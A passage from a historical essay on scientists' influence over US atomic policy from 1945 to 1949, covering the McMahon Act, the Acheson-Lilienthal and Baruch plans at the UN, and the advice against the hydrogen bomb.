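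The bill's opponents also had help inside the government. Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, used a parliamentary manoeuvre to delay the bill because he wanted a joint committee of both houses to deal with atomic energy. John Snyder, one of Truman's advisers, gave the President an analysis of the bill's faults, such as its neglect of peaceful research. Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. The scientists had a much better opening than in June, because the decision now belonged to Congress, whose members disagreed and had not yet settled it. In June, the Interim Committee had agreed on how to use the bomb before the Franck Report arrived.

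The Senate set up a special committee instead of the joint committee Vandenberg had wanted. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, took Condon as the committee's adviser. The senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill, which gave control to a commission of full-time civilians. They would oversee the production of fissile material and keep custody of the finished bombs. Groves objected to the civilian custody, the small military role and what he considered weak security. He also argued that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

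### What the public and the President thought

Most of the public did not share the views on secrecy of the scientists who campaigned against May-Johnson. Zaidi and Dafoe cite surveys from September 1945 in which about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, but about 90 per cent thought that the United States could not keep it for long and that others would soon build the weapon.

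These answers can both be held without much contradiction, since someone can expect a rival to catch up and still refuse to help. But they were bad news for the scientists, who usually argued that the country should seek an agreement because there was no lasting secret. Most people already accepted that the secret wouldn't last, yet they resisted seeking an agreement.

Polls in October suggest that public support for an agreement depended heavily on what it required of the United States. Only 17 per cent supported international control through the UN Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. A promise not to use the bomb would have let the United States keep its bombs and plants, whereas international control might have required it to give them up.

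Oppenheimer could put his views to Truman in person, but it did him little good. After they met in October 1945, Truman described him as a "cry-baby scientist" who had spent most of the time wringing his hands and saying they had blood on them. Truman's account may be unfair, but the meeting almost certainly lowered his opinion of Oppenheimer. That same autumn, Truman gave up the May-Johnson bill under pressure from Congress, the public and his own staff. The scientists who organized that pressure had much less access to him than Oppenheimer did.

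### The spy reports of February 1946

In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies had sought atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Groves may have been the confidential source, though others suspect the FBI or the Justice Department. The story increased support for military control, which Groves favoured, and sharply reduced support for international control among both officials and the public. Even some scientists became less willing to back it, as rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists, was about to look into Oak Ridge.

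The news caught the scientists unprepared. They could have used it to argue that secrecy had already failed, but most people concluded that the country should guard its secrets more closely. TIME's *THE CONGRESS* reported that the senators on McMahon's committee all wanted to keep the secret, although scientists insisted there was none. The senators disagreed only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. Groves himself later played down how much the spies had achieved.

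McMahon's committee amended his bill to meet these fears, and opponents portrayed scientists who objected to the changes as potential spies. The Senate approved the bill on 1 June. Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored it in the House, defended its provisions on sharing information. She argued, as the scientists had for two years, that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, and added that the bill could preserve the country's lead in research. The House passed it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

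### What the Atomic Energy Act changed

The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five full-time civilian members and took over from the Manhattan Project on 1 January 1947. This was the scientists' clearest success so far. They had opposed a bill that the President, the War Department and the most senior scientific advisers supported, and had helped replace it with one they preferred.

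The scientists' victory was limited, however, because they did more to reduce the military's role in the new commission than to bring about civilian control itself. The May-Johnson bill had also provided for a commission. According to the Department of Energy, policymakers expected a largely civilian body to take over after the war, and Groves at first thought this would happen soon.

The Senate added a Military Liaison Committee to McMahon's bill, with members from the War and Navy Departments, so the armed forces kept a formal role. The Act also put "the common defense and security" above every peaceful aim and let the President order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that the military gained custody of nearly every weapon from Dwight Eisenhower's presidency onward. The military still needed the President's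 authority to use them, but the Act set no rules for their use.

The scientists lost most of the argument about secrecy. According to a history of classification published by the Federation of American Scientists, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". Civilians now ran the laboratories, but many of the wartime rules about what scientists could publish stayed in force. The Act created a legal category called Restricted Data for atomic information. Apart from the 1954 law that replaced it, the Act was the only US statute to set up a programme for restricting the spread of information. The National WWII Museum says that the Act relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge, which may be true compared with the May-Johnson bill.

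These rules also ended the wartime exchange of atomic information with Britain and Canada, a partnership Churchill had guarded against Bohr. Less than two years earlier, Roosevelt had promised Churchill at Hyde Park that it would continue. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Truman had not known about the promise and ignored it when he found out.

The campaign did little to give the younger scientists a regular voice in policy. The Act set up a General Advisory Committee of scientists, and its early members included Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi, all of whom had accepted the May-Johnson bill.

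### Did the domestic fight weaken the case for international control?

Bernstein has argued that the fight over domestic law drew the scientists' effort away from international control. The timing supports his argument, since Congress was considering McMahon's bill in 1946 during the same months that American officials wrote their plan for international control and presented it to the United Nations. The Federation had few people to follow both. Drueding describes international control as the goal the scientists wanted most but knew least how to pursue. The domestic bill gave them a clear opponent and a date for the next hearing, which helps explain why it took up their time.

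But the two causes were hard to separate. The scientists feared that military control at home would persuade other countries that the United States saw atomic energy only as a weapon. Truman's *Letter to Senator McMahon* urged Congress to act quickly because international issues were also waiting on the law, and asked that the new commission be able to carry out any inspection agreement at once. The fight over the May-Johnson bill also united the scientists, who had no national organization before October 1945 and might have taken longer to build one without it.

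It's also doubtful that more effort would have changed the result. The scientists did campaign for international control, sometimes in ways that had little chance of success. Inkstick describes how four of them at Oak Ridge wrote to 154 prominent people, mostly American and British, about creating a world government to which every nation would surrender its army. More than 100 replied, but the group didn't finish its report until 1947, after the United Nations talks had failed. At home, the scientists could find allies in Congress and threaten politicians with the loss of votes. They had no such way to pressure Stalin, and little influence over the few people around Truman who decided foreign policy.

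George Kennan, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, met members of the movement in the summer of 1946. In August he reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act that month, so Kennan was wrong if he meant American politics. He was closer to right about the scientists' hopes for world government.

Suspicion probably hurt the movement more than the time it spent on the McMahon bill. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee for Atomic Information, the movement's public education body, fired its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that the reason was political, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. From 1947 scientists who had been active in the movement found it harder to get security clearances, and in 1948 the House Un-American Activities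 Committee called Condon "one of the weakest links" in atomic security. In internal memos, the movement began telling members to separate their political opinions from scientific facts. By 1950 political attacks and a lack of money had largely ended the campaign.

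## September 1945 to December 1946: The Acheson-Lilienthal plan and its failure at the United Nations

While the younger scientists lobbied Congress about domestic law, officials took up the question that Bohr and Franck's group had cared about most: how to avoid an arms race with the Soviet Union. Stimson made the first serious proposal on 11 September 1945, shortly before he retired as Secretary of War. At Potsdam in July, he had wondered whether the United States could safely share the bomb with a police state, but he now thought that demanding more liberty for Soviet citizens in return would only cause resentment.

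In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that whether the Russians got the bomb in four years or in twenty mattered much less than whether they were willing partners by then. He warned that if the Americans kept negotiating about other things with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. Bohr had made a similar argument in 1944, before the United States used the weapon.

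Stimson wanted the United States to offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. The United States would also impound its existing bombs, and none of the three would use a bomb unless all three agreed. They might also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. He wanted Truman to talk to the British first, then make the offer directly to Moscow, and bring in France, China and the United Nations later. He doubted that the Soviets would take seriously a proposal from a large group of nations, many of them small.

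The memorandum did not mention inspection, and Stimson admitted that he might be gambling on Soviet good faith. He was also asking Stalin to gamble, because a freeze would have left the United States with a few impounded bombs on its own soil and the knowledge to make more, while the Soviet Union would have had neither.

Truman's cabinet discussed the future of the bomb on 21 September. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* supported Stimson completely, but Stimson left office that month. On 8 October Truman said that the United States would not tell other countries how to make atomic bombs. The Soviet news agency TASS reported a Washington newspaper's prediction that the Russians would now work on a bomb "with redoubled energy".

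### The Bush plan and the Moscow conference

Truman had ruled out sharing the technology but had not said what he wanted instead. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), by 23 October he had still not told Byrnes what he wanted to discuss with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, who was due in Washington in about three weeks.

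Bush supplied a plan on 5 November. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe it, a UN agency would first spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research everywhere. The United Nations would then set up inspections, while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, leaving the most secret techniques until last. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Bohr's published memoranda had not put the steps in order. Bush's plan let each government check whether the others had kept their promises before it gave up anything more valuable.

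Byrnes also wanted to know what to do with American bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the United States keep producing fissile material but store it in bars instead of making it into bombs. It could announce this publicly and later invite international inspectors to check the bars. The only drawback, they wrote, was that the country would need time to prepare the material before using it, and this delay would show others that it was not planning a sudden attack. Groves's signature is striking because he is usually remembered for guarding the American monopoly.

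On 15 November, Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, called for a UN commission on atomic energy. They promised to share basic science but said they would withhold industrial information until safeguards existed. Byrnes then prepared to take a version of Bush's plan to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow. In May he had told Szilard that the bomb might make Russia more manageable, but Zaidi and Dafoe write that he changed his approach after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. State Department officials changed the plan to allow a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

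In Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on the agenda and surprised Byrnes by accepting the commission. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that they insisted on one change, which made the commission accountable on security matters to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Byrnes agreed. The General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Its twelve members were the eleven countries on the Security Council and Canada.

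### Oppenheimer and the board of consultants

Byrnes now needed a detailed policy to present to the new commission. On 7 January he had appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, with Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee recruited five consultants who could work on the problem almost full time. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. The others were Oppenheimer, the only physicist, and three executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

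The group began by studying nuclear physics. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recalled in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that the group's "qualified members" had helped the others to understand the science on which any control would depend. Thomas, a chemist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, could explain part of it, but Oppenheimer knew far more than anyone else in the group about how bombs and reactors worked. The consultants then visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and questioned engineers and geologists. They had expected only to list several options, with the strengths and weaknesses of each. After a month, they agreed that a plan was possible and settled what it should contain.

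According to the Department of Energy, the board followed Oppenheimer's lead in building the plan around an Atomic Development Authority, a UN body that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. Oppenheimer also wrote much of the report. In a 1948 article quoted in Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), he explained that scientists had hoped to use atomic energy to see whether "international barriers might not be broken down". Bohr had shared this hope, but he had only one interview each with Churchill and Roosevelt. Oppenheimer now had the official standing to turn it into an organization with specific powers, and about seven weeks to work on it with four capable colleagues whose job was to recommend a policy.

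The consultants believed that anyone who studied the facts as closely as they had would reach a similar conclusion. They may have been right, but this was also a weakness, because senators and Soviet diplomats had not spent seven weeks with Oppenheimer and would see only the finished plan.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they started from, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check that countries obeyed. This was the obvious way to control the bomb, and the Franck Report had included a roughly similar scheme.

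Their main technical objection was that a country making bombs and a country making electricity do most of the same things: both mine uranium, and a reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium. An inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out whether its owners secretly meant to misuse the product. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that this would take 300 inspectors at a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes by forcing a gas through fine barriers. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked.

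The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job. An agency that did no research would fall behind, and its staff could not recognize a factory that used a method they had never heard of. Every inspection would imply doubt about the host country's honesty, and accusations of bribery or harassment would follow. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

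The board proposed to solve this by changing what counted as a violation. Only the Authority would be allowed to mine uranium, so any national mine would break the rules, whatever its owners said it was for. Inspectors would only have to find the mine, not prove what anyone intended to do with the ore. The same would apply to reactors that made plutonium and plants that separated isotopes.

The plan depended on uranium being indispensable, as the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process, so the Authority would control both. The consultants dismissed a claim that scientists would soon extract atomic energy from clay, and they doubted that anyone would reproduce on earth the fusion of light nuclei that powers the sun. The United States achieved fusion in a hydrogen device in November 1952,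 but the device needed a fission explosion to start it, so control of uranium would have covered that weapon as well.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The Authority would have a monopoly on mining and refining uranium and thorium, separating uranium-235, making and extracting plutonium, and studying atomic explosives. Barnard and colleagues gave the Authority the study of explosives so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger. The Authority would own the ore, the plants and the fissile material, and its geologists would keep surveying the world for new deposits.

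Governments and private companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and research, and run small research reactors on fuel leased from the Authority. Later they could run large power reactors, though the board considered these only marginally safe. It estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a small number of bombs. The power reactors could not make their own fuel, so the Authority would have to make it in dangerous reactors. Those would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt the licensed reactors produced, so about half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

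If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the country to admit inspectors. The consultants did not say what would happen if the country refused. They also left open how to compensate mine owners and how to decide which country's mines to work first.

### What would happen if a country seized a plant

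The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in, and the consultants thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing those on its territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as their work became known, estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to influence a war.

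Suppose countries A and B each have similar Authority plants, and A expels the Authority's staff. B knows at once that something is wrong, because the expulsion has no innocent explanation. B then has about a year to take over the Authority's plants on its own territory, prepare its defences or attack A before A has a useful number of bombs.

Now suppose B's government argues for two months and takes over its plants on 1 March. If both countries need 12 months to produce bombs, A will have them on 1 January of the next year and B on 1 March. A's lead is two months, the time B spent arguing. But A might have designed its bombs and trained its workers in secret, so that it needs only six months after seizing its plants. It would then have bombs by 1 July, eight months before B.

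So a year's warning would protect other countries only if they acted on it. The Authority could try to detect secret preparations through its surveys and contacts with laboratories, but it could not make a frightened or divided government act quickly. A country with no plants would have to rely on one that had them. Even so, eight months' warning of a few bombs would have been much better than the surprise attack with hidden bombs that Franck's group feared.

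### The staged transfer

The United States would have taken a large risk by giving up its monopoly all at once. Acheson's committee therefore insisted that the transfer happen in steps, according to Wu. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, then production plants, and finally work on explosives.

The United States would share its secrets in a similar order. During the negotiations, it would reveal enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this information could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. Once the Authority existed, it would receive most of the remaining science. It would learn industrial techniques when it was ready to run plants, and how to build a bomb when it began research on explosives.

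The plan left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee pointed out that nothing in it required the country to stop when the Authority began work. Barnard and colleagues reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the plants would still be on American soil and the United States would still have the advantage.

This could hardly have reassured a Soviet reader. The consultants treated the timetable as a matter for diplomats, one that would affect whether countries accepted the plan but not whether it worked. But the two governments disagreed most about the timetable. The Soviet Union would have to admit foreign geologists near the beginning, while the United States could keep its bombs until an unspecified date near the end.

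### Denaturing

The board's category of safe reactors relied on denaturing, which means mixing fissile material with another isotope to spoil it for bombs, as the Franck Report had suggested. If uranium-235 is diluted with uranium-238, too many neutrons in a bomb strike uranium-238 nuclei, which rarely split in a way that sustains an explosive reaction. A reactor can still use the mixture because a moderator slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 easily. Plutonium-239, the usual bomb material, can be mixed with plutonium-240, which sometimes splits by itself and releases stray neutrons. These can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. In both cases the added isotope is chemically identical to the bomb material, so a thief could not remove it by ordinary chemistry.

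Newspaper readers took this to mean that scientists had found a way to make atomic energy harmless. Groves called together twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer, Compton and Seaborg, to correct this impression. Their statement appears in a State Department press release of 9 April 1946, now titled *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They warned that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe. A country would probably need one to three years to build a plant that removed the added isotope and to process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but it might need only some months if it already had such a plant. In some cases denatured material could be used directly, in a much weaker bomb.

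Later experience made denaturing look worse. Uranium that is 20 per cent uranium-235 is too dilute for a practical bomb, but the Authority would already have done about nine tenths of the separation work needed to make bomb material from natural uranium. A country that obtained this diluted uranium could finish enriching it in a fairly small plant. Plutonium was a bigger problem, because designers learned to cope with the early neutrons, and in 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, because a bomb-maker would still need time and equipment to enrich the diluted material.

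The Authority could have kept its monopoly on mines and dangerous plants without denaturing, but it would also have had to run or closely guard many of the reactors that the consultants wanted to leave to national governments. Governments and companies that hoped to profit from atomic power would then have been less likely to accept the plan.

### Why Truman chose Baruch

Acheson's committee, including Groves, endorsed the report as the most constructive analysis it had seen. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion. No other group of atomic scientists had gained as much access to policymakers, and the government seemed close to adopting their proposal. But in mid-March Truman had already chosen Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission.

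Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents of both parties, and the Senate trusted him. Truman needed that trust because the Senate would have to approve any treaty, and many senators feared giving away the secret of the bomb. Wu reports that the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing, once Baruch had pledged in writing that the United States would sign no treaty and reveal no secrets without safeguards in place. Choosing Baruch improved the chances of Senate approval, but it also made Stalin less likely to accept an agreement.

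Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he resented the publication of the report. Byrnes and Truman convinced him that his views would count, though Truman and Baruch later disagreed about how much authority Baruch had received. Baruch chose advisers mainly from business, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Hancock objected to keeping the consultants on because he thought scientists carried their "inelasticity" into international politics.

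Baruch asked the consultants to stay, but they refused, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticize him. They attended some meetings with his staff and Acheson's committee but no longer had any control over the text. They could still object in public, but Baruch had adopted their Authority, so attacking his plan might have helped to defeat theirs. The wider scientists' movement could not do much either. It was still busy with the McMahon bill, and it had beaten the May-Johnson bill by lobbying members of Congress before a vote, whereas Congress was not due to vote on Baruch's instructions.

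### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented his plan to the UN commission in New York on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and the transfer by stages but changed several clauses.

Baruch's best-known change was to add punishment for violations. According to the Department of Energy, the earlier plan deliberately omitted any mention of enforcement, to avoid suggesting that the Americans distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted a list of violations, such as possessing a bomb, and "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who committed them. Zaidi and Dafoe write that the punishment could have included atomic attack.

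Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto over such punishments, so that a great power could not protect itself after breaking the agreement. The principle was reasonable, since a treaty that bound only weak countries would not have prevented an arms race between strong ones. But removing the veto offered little practical protection, because the only punishment likely to stop a great power was war, and other countries could fight without the Council's permission. Baruch made the veto a central issue even though doing so gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to object.

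Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the Soviets would have to reveal secret information first, and the United States could then withdraw having given up very little. They list the survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had also wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials, so Baruch made an existing imbalance more rigid.

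Baruch's change to mining has received less attention, but it damaged the logic of the original plan. The consultants had wanted the Authority to run every uranium mine, so that anyone else's mine would be proof of a violation. Baruch wanted to protect private business, so his version would have let companies keep mining and refining under the Authority's supervision. Inspectors would again have had to check whether a legal mine was sending some of its ore to an illegal customer, the kind of inspection the consultants had called unworkable.

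### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June. He proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would arrange the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries complied. The Security Council veto would remain.

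The three plans differed as follows, according to the board's report and to Wu and Zaidi and Dafoe.

| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them and does the mining | Private companies mine, under supervision | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
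| First step | Survey and control of raw materials | Survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Destroyed once the Authority is established | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, for listed violations | Left to each country's laws |
| Veto | Not discussed | Removed for punishments | Kept |

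Gromyko was asking the United States, the only country with bombs, to destroy them before anyone had worked out how to inspect the Soviet Union, while Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to open its territory before the United States disarmed. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that the Soviet government never expected the Americans to accept Gromyko's proposal, and made it for propaganda and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

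The commission then asked its Scientific and Technical Committee whether control was possible. In the autumn, the committee reported that it could find no scientific reason to think effective control was technically impossible. The Soviet member accepted this but called the conclusions hypothetical, because most of the information came from the Americans and was incomplete. The scientists had agreed on the part of the question they could answer, but their agreement did not bring the governments any closer.

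At the end of December, ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Wu shows that it took place in the commission. Twelve countries took part, and the Council had only eleven members. No country had a veto in the commission, so the report passed and went to the Council. The Soviet Union could veto it there, and the Council had the final say because of the condition that Byrnes had accepted in Moscow.

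Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the commission, whose members talked until they declared a deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's reports that summer. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but could not compel anyone to carry it out. The Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

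### Was failure overdetermined?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes, each enough on its own. If they are right, a better negotiator than Baruch would have failed too.

Of the possible causes, Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the most likely to have been enough on its own to defeat the plan. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a committee to build one as quickly as possible. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, one of Baruch's aides, that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Russians to accept inspection. His account comes from Baruch's side, and one private conversation can't show what Stalin would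 have done in other circumstances, but it fits Soviet behaviour at the UN and the scale of the Soviet programme.

Espionage made the American offer less attractive. Klaus Fuchs had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Americans tested it, and Soviet scientists closely copied that design for their own first test. Acheson's committee worried that the plan's first disclosures might save a rival as much as a year. Stalin already had more useful information than those disclosures contained, and had obtained it without admitting inspectors. But espionage alone probably does not explain the plan's failure. Without it, the Soviet bomb might have come a year or two later, but Stalin would still have wanted one in 1946, and arguably would have been more reluctant to stop while he was further behind.

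A deeper difficulty was that inspections could endanger the country being inspected. To detect secret mines and plants, the Authority's staff would have to learn where Soviet industry was and how far the bomb programme had got. In 1946 only the United States could have used this knowledge for an atomic attack. But if the Americans destroyed their bombs before inspectors had searched the Soviet Union, they might be disarmed while Stalin was secretly arming. Smaller steps could have reduced these risks, but whatever the order of the steps, one side would have had to expose itself before it could be sure of the other.

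American support for international control was also weak. The Army had discharged nearly 7 million people by April 1946 and was down to about 1.4 million by the end of June. Wu notes that this made the bomb seem more necessary for balancing Soviet troops in Europe. The spy scare had hardened opinion in Congress, and the new domestic law forbade sharing industrial information until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. On 1 July, two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began testing atomic bombs against ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating only for propaganda. If so, a sudden Soviet concession would have embarrassed Washington and might still not have produced a treaty.

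Either the Soviet or the American position in the summer of 1946 was therefore probably enough on its own to prevent an agreement. Baruch's stand on the veto was probably not decisive, because the dispute over who had to go first would have remained without it. Bernstein similarly concluded in a 1974 article that neither power would take the risks that the other required.

### The case for a missed chance

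Historians who think the powers missed a chance for agreement usually place it before June 1946. Martin Sherwin, for example, has emphasized Roosevelt and Churchill's decision to reject Bohr's approach. On this view, American secrecy and the bombing of Hiroshima helped create the distrust that later made agreement impossible. If so, it is misleading to treat Soviet hostility and American caution as separate causes, because each government was partly reacting to the other.

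An agreement looks more achievable in the autumn of 1945 than in the following summer. Stimson wanted to approach Moscow before the spy scandal, Churchill's "Iron Curtain" speech and the crisis over Soviet troops in Iran. He was also willing to offer a halt to American bomb production at the start. The Soviets were unexpectedly cooperative in Moscow that December. Wu argues that the Americans later relied too heavily on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed from an agreement. Shane Maddock, quoted by Zaidi and Dafoe, goes further and calls Baruch's plan an "obvious propaganda ploy".

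This case is persuasive about American policy but weaker about Soviet policy. Beria's committee was already at work when Stimson wrote his memorandum. In Moscow the Soviets agreed only to set up a commission, and made sure they could veto its recommendations. Under Stimson's freeze, Stalin would have had to stop while he had no bomb, and without inspection the Americans could not have known whether he had stopped. There is little evidence that he would have accepted, though Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

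A more limited step might have had a better chance than full international control. Bush and Groves's proposal to store fissile material in bars did not need Stalin's consent, a new world authority or a vote in the Security Council. It would have shown that the United States was willing to make the first concession, though it would not have stopped the Soviet programme. The concession would have been small, since the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947. American negotiators never tried it, and nobody can say whether Stalin would have made a concession in return.

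## 1949–1972: The hydrogen bomb advice, Oppenheimer's removal and the later treaties

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly, and some American scientists responded by calling for a far more powerful weapon. This was the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. Nobody yet knew how to build one, so scientists had another chance to influence decisions about a weapon before it existed.

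This time the leading sceptics held official posts. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, and Conant, Fermi and Rabi were members. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the committee had almost always had the last word on technical questions.

### The advice against the Super

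The commission asked the committee whether to begin an "all-out" effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. Once a design worked, builders could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. The committee expected the bomb to be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and to cause damage over hundreds of square miles.

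All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, though they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, they recommended studying how to make fissile material faster and working harder on battlefield bombs.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super. They argued that anyone who used it would be deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also doubted that the country needed it. They thought an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from starting its own, and that if the Soviets ever used such a weapon, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. They hoped that holding back would set an example that put some limit on war.

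Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", and wanted Truman to invite other nations to join the United States in pledging not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country developing the weapon would have to test it, and others could probably detect the test from outside its borders. The Americans had just detected the Soviet atomic test this way. The proposal therefore avoided the main obstacle to the 1946 plan for international control, which would have sent foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

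The majority's hope of setting an example was the weakest part of the advice. Dean Acheson, by then Secretary of State, could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint, and Bundy writes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. Fermi and Rabi's proposal relied less on Soviet goodwill, since a test would expose a violation. The Soviets could still have done secret research up to the point of a test and then broken the pledge. But the physicist Herbert York later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that the United States could have waited for the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up in time.

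### Truman's decision

The campaign for the Super had begun three weeks before the committee met. On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues to commit as much money and talent to it as the first atomic bombs had required. Lawrence, Teller and another Berkeley physicist, Luis Alvarez, were soon pressing the case in Washington. Teller, who in 1945 had denied that scientists deserved a special say in how the bomb was used, was now lobbying for a more powerful bomb. Senator McMahon, whose bill the scientists had supported in 1946, sided with Teller. *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* was the longest letter he had ever sent the President, at about 5,000 words, and he apologized in it for the length.

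The Atomic Energy Commission (1949) reported to Truman in a memorandum on 9 November that its commissioners were divided. Lilienthal, the chairman, opposed building the Super at that time, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Smyth, who had written the official account of the Manhattan Project, argued that the government could more easily reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to build the Super if that failed and the military agreed. All five commissioners believed that the United States could detect a first Soviet test. They therefore had most of the elements of a proposal for a test ban, but none of them proposed one.

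Two weeks later, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) left out the idea of a secret approach and argued that if the United States renounced the weapon, the Soviet Union might be the only country to have it. He added that a "government of atheists" would not hold back for moral reasons. He warned that if Truman renounced the bomb and then changed his mind in a crisis, Moscow might take this as a sign of hostile intent. Strauss reminded Truman that in June 1945 the Scientific Panel, whose members included Oppenheimer and Fermi, had recommended research on fusion. That recommendation showed that they had once been more open to the idea, but it did not answer their objection to a crash programme.

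Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, to advise him. Johnson bypassed the other two and sent Truman a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, argued that a Soviet monopoly of the hydrogen bomb would be intolerable. By 19 January Truman thought the paper "made good sense". According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he complained that the military was blitzing him into it, but he seems to have had little doubt.

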